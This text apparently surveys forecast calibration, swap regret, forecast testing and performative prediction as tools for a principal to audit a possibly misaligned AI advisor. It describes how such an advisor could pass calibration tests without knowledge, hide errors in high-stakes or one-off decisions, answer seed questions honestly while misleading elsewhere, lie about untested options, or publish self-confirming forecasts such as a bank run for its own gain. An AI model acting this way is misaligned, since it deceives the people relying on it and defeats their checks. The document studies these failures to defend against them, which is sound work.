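For a long list of unrelated actions, the algorithms behind Peng's result need about $(\ln k)^{1/\delta}$ rounds to reach a swap regret of $\delta$ per round, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs about $k/\delta^2$. With a million actions and $\delta = 0.5$, the newer algorithms need roughly 200 rounds, compared with four million for Blum and Mansour's. With $\delta = 0.1$, they need about 250 billion, compared with 100 million. As with calibration, the new method helps only if the principal can tolerate large errors.

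### Checking calibration from a sample

A principal who receives forecasts may only want to know how well calibrated they are. In the batch setting, she could compute the calibration error on a sample of past cases, but the result can be badly wrong if the forecasts take many slightly different values.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no other measure can fully solve this problem. They call a measure actionable if it is never smaller than the swap regret of a principal who best-responds, and testable if its value on a large sample is close to its true value. In their example, the forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated. Almost surely, no two forecasts in a sample are equal, so a principal with a separate action for each forecast could have swapped each action for the one that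 suited the actual outcome. Her swap regret is at least 1/9 per case on every sample, however large. An actionable measure must therefore also be at least 1/9 on every sample, although its true value should be zero.

The principal can avoid this by rounding the forecast before she best-responds to it. Another option is to count only swaps that preserve the order of the forecasts, as the cutoff calibration error does. The last column shows the number of cases needed to bring the sampling error down to 0.01.

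| Measure | Swap regret it limits | Sampling error after $T$ cases | Cases for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst swap regret over all decisions | All swaps | Does not shrink | No number is enough |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | All swaps, with an adjusted response | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| Calibration error after rounding | All swaps, if she rounds | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Cutoff calibration error | Order-preserving swaps | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
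| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | All swaps, if she rounds at random | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ | 10,000 without the logarithm |

The restriction to order-preserving swaps is risky with a misaligned advisor. Suppose again that the advisor swaps the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, but with half of the patients in each group. In the treatment example, the principal loses 0.3 per patient on average. The best order-preserving correction is to treat nobody, which raises her average payoff by 0.3. Reversing the forecasts would raise it by 0.6.

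Bairaktari and colleagues propose the soft-binned measure to cover all swaps. It rounds each forecast at random to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, in such a way that the average stays the same. If $\pi_j$ is the share of cases at $j/m$ after rounding and $q_j$ is the true rate among them, the loss at that level of precision is

$$\max_{i}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j \le i} \pi_j \bigl(q_j - \tfrac{i+1}{m}\bigr)_+ + \sum_{j > i} \pi_j \bigl(\tfrac{i}{m} - q_j\bigr)_+ \Bigr],$$

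where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For each possible threshold, the first sum counts forecasts that were below it when the true rate was above, and the second counts the reverse. Coarser rounding makes this loss easier to estimate but hides more detail. The measure therefore takes the larger of the loss and $1/m$, and uses the power of two for $m$ that makes this as small as possible. If the result is $\alpha$, a principal who rounds her forecasts in the same way has a swap regret of at most $4\alpha$ per case.

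No measure that covers all swaps can have a sampling error that shrinks faster than $T^{-1/2}$, so the soft-binned measure is close to the best possible. The logarithm in its error still matters at realistic sample sizes. If we include it but ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about two million cases instead of 10,000, and the simpler rounded measure needs fewer than two million. In Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, however, estimates of the soft-binned measure varied less from sample to sample than those of the alternatives in most settings. Unlike the cutoff error, it also kept tracking swap regret when the best correction did not preserve the order of the forecasts.

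These measures are all for yes-or-no outcomes and protect principals whatever decision they face. A doctor who knows which decision she faces can just check for decision calibration. With 5,000 patients in the group for each action, chance shifts the average outcome by only about 0.007.

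## What a record of past forecasts can establish

Such a check covers only patients whose outcomes the doctor already has, but she needs to decide about the next one. If the advisor is a fixed program and the next patient comes from the same population, its average performance should carry over. She can rarely be sure of either condition, and a misaligned advisor might forecast well only until she relied on it. Economists have studied the more basic question of whether a record can show that a forecaster knows anything at all.

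### Passing a test without knowledge

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a test that compares the average forecast with how often the event occurs. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass it by saying 100% each day when his past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% when they have been too high, and 50% when their average has been exactly right. The sum of his forecasts then never differs from the number of times the event has occurred by more than 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within 0.005 of the event's actual frequency.

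After the first day, a forecaster using this strategy predicts that each day's weather will be the same as the previous day's. If wet and dry days alternate, he is wrong every day from the second onwards and still passes.

A calibration test would catch a forecaster if it never rains on the days when he says 100%. But Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can pass a calibration test on every sequence of outcomes. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this to every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and has at most a small chance $\varepsilon$ of failing anyone who announces the true probabilities. For any such test, a forecaster with no knowledge has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever happens.

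The proof resembles Hart's game between a forecaster and a rainmaker.

1. Suppose nature generates the outcomes by some random process, and the forecaster knows which one. He announces the probabilities that follow from it and passes with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, because the test rarely fails the truth.
2. Nature could also choose the process by lottery. But a lottery over processes is itself a random process, so he can announce the probabilities that follow from the lottery.
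3. He therefore has a good reply to every strategy nature could use. By the minimax theorem, he also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them.

Keeping the test secret does not solve the problem, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a mixture of known ones, and a mixture of tests that meet the two conditions also meets them (Foster and Vohra, *Calibration*, 2011). Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for records of any length, so more data does not help either if the test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Shmaya (2008) extends their result to tests that may take forever to reject a forecaster.

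### Tests that require knowledge

One way around these results is to ask the forecaster what he would have predicted in circumstances that never arose. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a test of this kind that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. A principal with a copy of an AI advisor could collect such predictions by running the copy on invented histories. However, Foster and Vohra warn that tests like this can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

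Another way to prevent a forecaster from passing a test without knowing the process is to limit his computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, treat a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes as encoding a large number followed by some possible factors. Their test fails a forecaster only if the factors turn out to be correct and he had given them a probability below $\varepsilon$ after seeing the number. Someone who announces the true probabilities fails with probability less than $\varepsilon$. But a forecaster who could pass without knowing the process would have to give the correct factors a reasonable probability for every number, so anyone could use his forecasts to factor large numbers. Most computer scientists doubt that any ordinary computer can do that quickly.

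Nobody would use this test on a weather forecaster, because rainfall does not encode the factors of large numbers. But the test shows that the ignorant strategies in Sandroni's theorem may need enormous computing power. This is less reassuring when the advisor has far more computing power than the principal. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical of a forecaster that passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated than the test.

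Comparing two forecasters is more practical. Suppose one advisor tells the umbrella seller the true chance of rain, which is 80% on some days and 20% on others, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated. Each day, she divides the probability the first advisor gave to the weather that occurred by the probability the second gave, and she multiplies these daily results into a running ratio. A day that goes the likelier way multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and any other day multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 30 days, 24 of which went the likelier way, the ratio is about 320 to 1 in favour of the first advisor. If the first advisor's probabilities are correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 to 1 against that advisor is at most 1%.

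*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a test along these lines can identify, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), the exception is when the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's anyway. Sandroni's argument fails here because the process that generates outcomes can be drawn at random, and the informed expert knows which one was drawn, while the uninformed expert can only forecast the average of the possible processes. But if neither expert is informed, both may pass a comparison test. The umbrella seller also cannot learn from the comparison whether the better advisor is holding something back.

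A principal who has her own beliefs can test an expert by comparing his forecasts with the ones her beliefs imply. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that under general conditions, her initial beliefs assign a high probability to this test separating informed from uninformed experts. The test rejects even an informed expert if she would quickly have learned the true probabilities on her own.

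She could also look at which contracts an advisor will accept. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) defines an expert as someone who can find things out. In the paper's example, one of two outcomes has a probability of 3/4, and a pilot study correctly identifies it three times out of four. Suppose a contract pays the advisor 36 for naming one outcome as less likely but charges it 80 if that outcome occurs. An advisor that thinks the outcomes equally likely and cannot run the study expects to lose 4, so it refuses. An advisor that can run the study for 4 lowers its chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8 and expects to gain 2 after the cost of the study, so it accepts.

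An ignorant advisor with strong opinions would still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, and that without the chance to learn, no such contract deters any charlatan. Screening advisors with contracts also assumes that the advisor wants the money, which may not be true of an AI system.

### Why an ignorant advisor can still be safe to follow

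A principal may not need to know whether her advisor is informed. Her guaranteed minimum payoff depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, so it holds even if the advisor passes the calibration test but knows nothing about what it is predicting.

The payoff floor comes from calibration, so she doesn't have it if the advisor has only passed a weaker test. An advisor that always predicts the last outcome passes the comparison of averages. But if patients alternate between not needing treatment and needing it, following this advisor makes her treat exactly the wrong ones, as the simple tally method did.

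In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya design a test for a decision maker who has an initial theory of how events unfold and is offered a new one. The test always passes a true theory, and it passes a false one only if adopting it would do no substantial harm compared with keeping her own. However, she judges the harm by her initial theory, and the verdict comes only after infinitely many rounds.

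*The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, by Olszewski and Peski, achieves something similar with a rule for dismissing the expert. The principal keeps an expert as long as her average payoff stays above what she would have earned without him. The expert gets a small share of her payoff and can choose an initial period in which she cannot dismiss him. If both are patient enough, she earns almost as much with an informed expert as she would if he had no interests of his own, and almost as much with an ignorant expert as she would with no expert.

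Without the initial period, her total payoff could fall below the default by at most the largest possible loss from a single case. This limit is useful if little is at stake in each case. But suppose an advisor has earned her 200 more than the default over 500 patients, and she could lose 10,000 on the next decision. Under the rule, she would dismiss the advisor only after losing the 10,000.

Foster and Vohra note that investors face the same problem with fund managers, who can use derivatives to earn steady returns while hiding a small risk of a very large loss. A manager who sells insurance against a crash that has a 1% chance of happening each month has a 79% chance of showing two years of unbroken profit.

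### When the errors fall on the important cases

Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 forecasts of 90% and 900 of them come true, so its calibration error is zero. But the 100 that fail are the ones behind the principal's most important decisions. When she acts on a forecast, she gains if it comes true and loses the same amount if it fails. That amount is 1 for each of the 900 routine decisions and 50 for each of the 100 important ones. If she acts on every forecast, she earns 900 − 5,000 = −4,100, whereas the forecasts led her to expect a gain of 4,720 and doing nothing would have earned her 0.

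The payoff floor does not apply, because its proof assumes that an action and an outcome together give the same payoff in every case. When the stakes vary, she needs the errors to cancel after she has weighted them by the stakes $w_t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(p_t - y_t) \approx 0 .$$

Here the routine cases contribute −0.1 each and the important ones contribute 50 × 0.9 = 45 each, so the sum is −90 + 4,500 = 4,410. Without the weights, it would be −90 + 90 = 0.

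An advisor that knew every outcome in advance could produce this record on purpose. It could give a 90% probability to 900 events it knew would happen, and these underestimates would be just large enough to offset 100 false forecasts that erred in the other direction. An honest advisor could produce the same record if the important cases were also the unusual ones, with which it had little experience.

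In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more general version of the problem. Suppose we know only that a predictor does at least as well on average as any human could, and that it can also predict trivial details that look random to people. Each time it gets one of these details right, it gains a lead over them that can offset being completely wrong about something important. If there are more trivial details than important questions, it can get every important question wrong and still match human performance on average.

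Suppose people can do no better than a 50% forecast on each of 1,000 trivial details, giving them a squared error of 0.25 on each. A predictor that forecasts every detail correctly with certainty has a total error 250 points lower than theirs. If people then average a squared error of 0.1 on important questions and the predictor's error is 1, its lead shrinks by 0.9 points per question. It can therefore be completely wrong on 277 important questions and still have a lower total error than people.

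Christiano's remedy is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself as well as with people. One modification is a team that uses the predictor for trivial details and human judgement for important questions. In the example, the team's total error is about 28 and the predictor's is 277, so the predictor fails the comparison. The modifications could also include every simple formula that takes the predictor's output as an input.

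Swap regret is similar, except that a swap rule depends only on the action, while Christiano's team also considers whether the question is important. An ordinary swap rule would have to treat all 1,000 forecasts of 90% alike, and it could not have earned her more than 0.

Christiano found this remedy unsatisfying. Like the payoff floor, it allows serious errors in a few cases. With a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ against the modifications, a predictor that makes a million forecasts can fail completely on about 1,000 important questions. His later essay *low stakes alignment* therefore treats such questions separately. It calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and guarantees about averages suit such situations well.

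### Checking the high-stakes cases separately

If the principal can tell in advance which cases have high stakes, she can make them a group and require multicalibration. In the example, the forecast for this group is 90% and the true rate is zero. She could notice the error after the first three of the 100 failures, because if the forecasts were right, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. Recalibrating within the group would then lower the forecasts, and she would stop acting on them.

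She has to assign the label before she knows the outcome, as with Dawid's test sets. The cases also have to recur, since she only finds out about a problem from the first few failures. One label may be too coarse if stakes within the group vary widely, say from 50 to 5,000, because the advisor can concentrate its errors on the cases with the highest stakes. She should therefore also weight the errors by the stakes. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) proposes weights of this kind for investors. They depend on how much each error affects the decision and are larger where trading costs or the risk of extreme losses are high.

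A simpler check is the gap between expected and actual payoffs, which Zhao and colleagues used to define decision calibration. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) applies this check to the costs of decisions based on weather forecasts. For the 1,000 forecasts in the example, the gap is 4,720 + 4,100 = 8,820, which shows that something is badly wrong but not which cases are responsible.

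A second model can help find them. Every forecast implies an estimate of its own error, as Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) explain in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* If the true probability is $p$, as forecast, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. The 1,000 forecasts average exactly 0.09, so they look fine overall, but the error is 0.01 on each routine case and 0.81 on each important one. A model that learned to predict these differences from the features of a case would reveal where the forecasts fail. Gollakota and colleagues prove that predicting the error more accurately than the forecaster's own estimate is essentially equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration.

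The method has a blind spot at forecasts of 50%, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. One suggested remedy is to use several error measures with different blind spots. A hospital may be able to find failures in an X-ray model that the developer could not, because the hospital has patients' histories and doctors' observations. A principal can likewise use her private information to audit her advisor.

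### How many cases she needs

If $n$ independent cases share a true rate $q$, the observed rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} .$$

The standard error is at most 0.1 for 25 cases, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 2,500. How precise she needs to be depends on how close the decision is. If the forecast is 0.7, treatment is a mistake only if the true rate is at least 0.2 lower. That gap is two standard errors with 25 cases, so a small group may be enough. If the forecast is 0.55, the gap is only 0.05, and she would need about 400 cases for the same confidence.

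These numbers apply to each combination of group and forecast value or action she wants to check. Ten groups and two actions, at 100 cases each, require 2,000 cases. Rare disasters require more cases. If she can accept a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

Cases give less information when they are not independent. If every pair of cases has a correlation of 0.1, 100 cases give about as much information about the rate as nine independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) addresses this problem in a method for combining experts' judgements. The method scores experts on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows, and gives more weight to those who do well. The paper corrects the scores for dependence between the seed questions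 and tests the correction on eight simulated experts who answer 20 of them. Twenty questions is already a small sample, and it gives even less information if the answers all depend on the same state of the economy.

Even a large independent sample shows only how an advisor behaves on cases like those in it, and the advisor may behave differently on others. This limit also applies to the measures that Bairaktari and colleagues call testable.

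### A single irreversible decision

Statistics cannot check a forecast for a decision that happens only once. Suppose a government must decide whether to evacuate a city, and the advisor puts the chance of a catastrophic flood at 10%. The government must act before it knows the outcome, and even the outcome would not settle whether the forecast was right. A flood can happen when the true chance is 10%, and the absence of a flood is only 1.8 times as likely if the true chance is 10% as if it is 50%.

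A government might have a well-calibrated record of several hundred forecasts of minor floods. Applying that record to a catastrophic flood assumes that the advisor treats both kinds of flood in the same way. The record cannot support this assumption, because an honest advisor would have produced the same forecasts as one that was waiting to deceive the government on a decision that mattered. Multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, does not help either, since the group of catastrophic floods has only one member. The government could still limit how much the forecast changes its decision, as a trust region limits the size of each step in optimization.

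If money can make up for a bad outcome, the principal can ask whoever supplies the forecast to insure it. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who gains $10 from a product if it works for her and loses $2 if it does not. A forecaster says it has a 50% chance of working, so her expected gain is $4. She offers to pay the forecaster $6 if the product works, in return for $6 if it does not. Alice then ends up with $4 whether or not the product works, and the bet is fair if the forecast is right.

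In general, she bets the difference between her payoffs under the two outcomes, and she receives exactly the expected payoff that the forecast implied for the action she chose. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. But over many customers, Zhao and Ermon's algorithm adjusts the forecasts and their margins of error so that the average loss shrinks towards zero, even if some customers know more than the forecaster and try to exploit it.

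The insurance does not cover opportunities that Alice misses. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that the product will almost never work, she does not buy it, has nothing to insure and never gets the $10. A company also cannot insure a city against destruction if it could not pay the claim.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A record may also lack outcomes because of the principal's own decisions, as with the patients she leaves untreated. Similarly, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to him. Suppose the bank gains 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 1 from each that is not, and it rejects 1,000 applicants because its advisor gives each a 20% chance of repaying.

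The bank could lend to 25 of the 1,000 applicants, chosen at random. If the forecast is right, it loses 15 on average. If all 25 repay, it knows that the forecast was far too low and can lend to the others. The bank has to choose the 25 itself and keep the choice secret from the advisor, which could otherwise give accurate forecasts for only those 25. A doctor can run the same test with a mild drug, but she can't withhold an antidote from random patients to find out who would die without it.

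Other outcomes arrive too late to guide the decisions that depend on them. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied pundits' ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, and 15% of them came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, and 12% came true. Recalibration would have corrected both groups, but only after ten years. A principal who makes 1,000 decisions a year on such forecasts will have made 10,000 before she can check the first forecast.

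She can shorten the wait by asking for forecasts of something that happens sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks within three months. She can check those forecasts, but she still has to know how well shrinkage predicts survival. If the advisor can identify treatments that shrink tumours without prolonging life, it can recommend them and still have a perfect forecasting record.

### Questions without known answers

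Sometimes nobody will ever learn the answer to a question, or the principal wants an AI advisor because people can't work it out. For example, she might ask whether a large program contains a hidden back door. She can test the advisor on programs in which experts have already found back doors, but this shows only how well it detects the kind that experts can find.

Christiano raised this problem for systems that learn from questions with known answers. Many rules fit such questions equally well, including giving the true answer and giving the answer that people would believe. These two rules agree wherever people are right, so a record of only those cases cannot show which one a system follows. Christiano was sceptical of plans that rely on a system to pick the right rule by itself. He pointed out that if people could produce examples on which the rules differ, they could use them for training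 as well as testing.

Cooke's seed questions have the same limitation. An advisor that can tell which questions are seeds can answer those honestly and mislead the analyst about the rest. Mixing the seeds in with the real questions makes this harder only if the two kinds look alike, and questions that people can answer may look different from those they can't.

The principal is in a better position if she can check an answer she could not have found herself. She may be unable to factor a very large number, but if the advisor gives her the factors, she can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. She then doesn't need a record of past answers or a view about the advisor's motives.

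## Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead the principal if the forecasts helped to produce those outcomes. Regret compares what she earned with what another action would have earned on the same outcomes. This comparison works in the treatment example because whether a patient needs treatment does not depend on whether he gets it. It would fail if the outcome were recovery, since treatment can affect whether he recovers.

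Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%, but the advisor reports that A cures only 20%. A doctor who believes this gives B to 100 patients, and 25 recover, as forecast. The regret formula assigns drug A the same 25 recoveries, so her calculated regret is zero, even though A would have cured 50.

A forecast can also change the outcome if other people hear it and respond. The theorems about calibration against an adversary allow each outcome to depend on all earlier forecasts but not on the current one, and that condition fails when people respond to the current forecast. Derr and colleagues call one purpose of calibration "self-realization", but their definitions assume a fixed distribution of outcomes, so those definitions cannot distinguish a forecast of what would have happened anyway from one that comes true because people believed it.

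### Two forecasts that both come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability of $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

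$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is self-confirming if $f(p) = p$, which here holds at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 30% is not self-confirming, because it leads to a run only about 25% of the time.

Suppose a banking supervisor publishes her advisor's forecasts for 100 such banks. She can arrange an emergency loan for each bank in advance, at a cost of 2. A run costs her 10 at a bank without a loan and 4 at a bank with one, and the loans do not affect what depositors do. Her best response is to arrange a loan if the forecast is above one third.

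| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs among 100 banks | 10 | 90 |
| Best response | No loans | Loans for all |
| Her total loss | 100 | 560 |
| Loss with the other action | 240 | 900 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Swap regret | 0 | 0 |

An advisor that profits from emergency loans would choose 90%. This forecast costs her 460 more than the other one, but her record shows no error and no regret. The payoff floor doesn't help either, because it compares her payoff with the payoffs of fixed actions in the world that the forecasts created. Without any forecasts, there might have been few runs.

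The bank advisor has more power than one that only withholds information, because its forecasts can change the number of runs. The prosecutor could sort the defendants as he liked, but 30 of every 100 were still guilty.

Recalibration does not remove this power, because the advisor can still steer the outcome by choosing the first forecast. Suppose the supervisor publishes that forecast, then each month publishes the rate of runs she saw the month before. If the advisor starts at 65%, runs occur at 66% of banks, so she publishes 66% next, and the forecasts climb towards 90%. If it starts at 55%, they fall towards 10%.

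### When a correct forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a self-confirming forecast can exist. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), one exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event when the published forecast is $p$. Since $f(0)$ is at least 0 and $f(1)$ is at most 1, a continuous $f$ must satisfy $f(p) = p$ for some $p$.

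There may be no correct forecast if the probability of the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. Many cases follow without distancing, and few follow with it. A forecast above 50% is therefore too high because it triggers distancing, while a forecast of 50% or less is too low because the government doesn't act and many cases follow.

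In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the study of such problems its current mathematical form and called it performative prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can be multicalibrated even if outcomes jump in response to forecasts. The result requires that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not which cases arise. After $n$ cases, the error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, as fast as when forecasts have no influence.

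The result depends on which tests the forecaster has to pass. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could alternate each week between 50% and 51%. Many cases would follow every forecast of 50% and few would follow every forecast of 51%, so there would be many cases in half the weeks. A test that treats nearby forecasts alike would find almost no error. But a hospital that opened extra wards only when the forecast was above 50% would open them in the weeks when it did not need them.

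Perdomo also shows that multicalibrated forecasts can be the least accurate ones available. Suppose that announcing any probability makes it the true probability of the outcome. A forecaster who always says 50% is then calibrated in every group, but has an expected squared error of 0.25, the largest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have no error.

The theory calls a predictor performatively stable if no alternative better fits the data that this predictor produced. It calls a predictor performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower error on the data that the alternative itself would produce. The forecast of 50% is stable but far from optimal. Neither standard depends on what the principal wants, unless her own payoffs replace the squared error. For example, the bank forecasts of 10% and 90% both have a squared error of 0.09.

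### Rewarding accuracy can reward influence

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster its highest expected score for reporting its true belief, if the report cannot affect the outcome. Such rules seem a natural way to train an "oracle AI", which answers questions but does not act. Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when the answers affect the outcomes.

In the bank example, the expected squared errors are as follows.

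| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The advisor gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement overstates the risk, but it also makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. An advisor that cared only about its score would therefore do best by causing a run.

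The problem also arises when only one forecast is self-confirming and the advisor has little influence. Suppose the only self-confirming forecast is 70%, and raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by two. The advisor minimises its expected squared error by forecasting about 77%, which makes the true probability about 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at the edge of the possible range.

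In 948 randomly generated problems with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were simple simulations with linear influence, so they are weak evidence of how large the error would be in a real market or epidemic.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found the problem in a model of yes-or-no forecasts and identified a simple class of scoring rules that avoids it in that model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, some scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. But if the outcome's probability can change as much as the forecast does, keeping the error within 0.01 with their rule makes accuracy about 130,000 times as important near a probability of 2/3 as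 near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Another approach is to choose the forecast that scores best while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, update those probabilities to account for the forecast, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process leads to a self-confirming forecast and gives the advisor no reason to prefer one such forecast to another. Which forecast it reaches then depends on where it starts, as with the supervisor's monthly corrections.

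### Forecasts for each action

If the forecast affects the outcome only through the principal's action, she can ask for a separate forecast for each action. In the Covid-19 example, the advisor would forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the government does.

Boeken and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that the forecast must add no information about the outcome once we know the action. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If we know only which variables can affect which others, this is also the only condition that guarantees a correct forecast.

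The supervisor does not meet the condition if she publishes her forecasts, because depositors react to the forecasts themselves. She could meet it by keeping the forecasts private, as long as depositors cannot infer them from her loans.

With conditional forecasts, we can again measure regret against fixed outcomes. For each patient, we can list two facts: whether drug A would cure him and whether drug B would. The doctor's choice does not change either fact, so the earlier theorems apply to forecasts of the pair. However, those theorems assume that she eventually learns both facts, whereas she sees only the result of the drug she gave.

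This gap lets the advisor lower its expected error by lying about the drug the doctor doesn't give. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm uses the same probabilities as drugs A and B. If the advisor is honest, the doctor gives A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the advisor reports 20% for A, she gives B, and the error falls to about 0.19 because a 25% chance is easier to predict. The forecast for B is perfectly calibrated, and she never tests the one for A.

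Boeken and colleagues describe several repairs.

- The principal can reward the advisor mainly for her own payoff, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If a cure is worth 1 and the bonus is at most 0.2, the advisor expects about 0.65 by being honest and 0.41 by lying about A. She has to know that the gap between the drugs is larger than the bonus.
- She can subtract an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the advisor's error, so that easy outcomes earn no extra credit. The lie about A then gains nothing, but it costs nothing either, so an advisor with another reason to prefer B could still tell it.
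- She can choose the drug partly at random and give more weight to the drug she uses less. If 10% of patients get A, each of their results counts ten times. The advisor's expected score then includes the full penalty for the lie.

The first two repairs work only if the advisor cares about its reward. Randomisation is useful even if the advisor doesn't, because it lets the doctor check the forecasts herself. The bank could do the same by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants.

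*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) uses random assignment to extend omniprediction to decisions that affect outcomes. Its forecaster gives a probability for every combination of person and decision. For each utility function, the forecasts must correctly predict the average payoff from following each rule in a benchmark class and from best-responding to the forecasts themselves. The proof then works as it did for ordinary omniprediction. If each of these predictions is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, a principal who best-responds to the forecasts falls short of the best benchmark rule by at most $2\varepsilon$.

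Checking a forecast separately for each kind of pupil and each decision is not enough. Suppose a school has two equally common kinds of pupil and two support programmes. The first programme gives one kind an 80% chance of graduating and the other kind a 20% chance, and the second programme reverses these chances. If pupils are assigned at random, half of each kind graduate, and so do half of the pupils in each programme. A forecast of 50% for everyone therefore looks right for both kinds and both programmes, but is useless for choosing between the programmes. It fails if the test also includes the rule that gives each pupil the suitable programme, because 80% of pupils would graduate under that rule.

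Kim and Perdomo assume that decisions change people's outcomes but not their characteristics. For example, a school's decision does not change a pupil's past test scores. Their framework does not cover loan applicants who change their behaviour to improve their scores from a known algorithm, or bank runs, where each depositor's outcome depends on what the others do.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

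Some researchers want to build an advisor with no reason to prefer one self-confirming forecast to another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset and a broad prior. The predictor could forecast the effects of its answers, but its training would not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

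The proposal has three main parts.

1. The training data separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, while most text becomes a record that a certain source said something. The predictor then has to explain why people say what they say, including when they express goals or lie, instead of learning to talk like them.
2. Training is "consequence-invariant". Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor by the effects of using them. This excludes reinforcement learning towards preferred future outcomes.
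3. Separate code decides which forecasts to release. It withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer.

The separate code also deals with self-confirming forecasts. It checks which of the possible numbers would come true if published. If several would, a misaligned advisor could exploit the freedom to choose among them, so the code chooses instead, using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, it could publish 10%. If no number would come true, the code can publish one that would come as close as possible.

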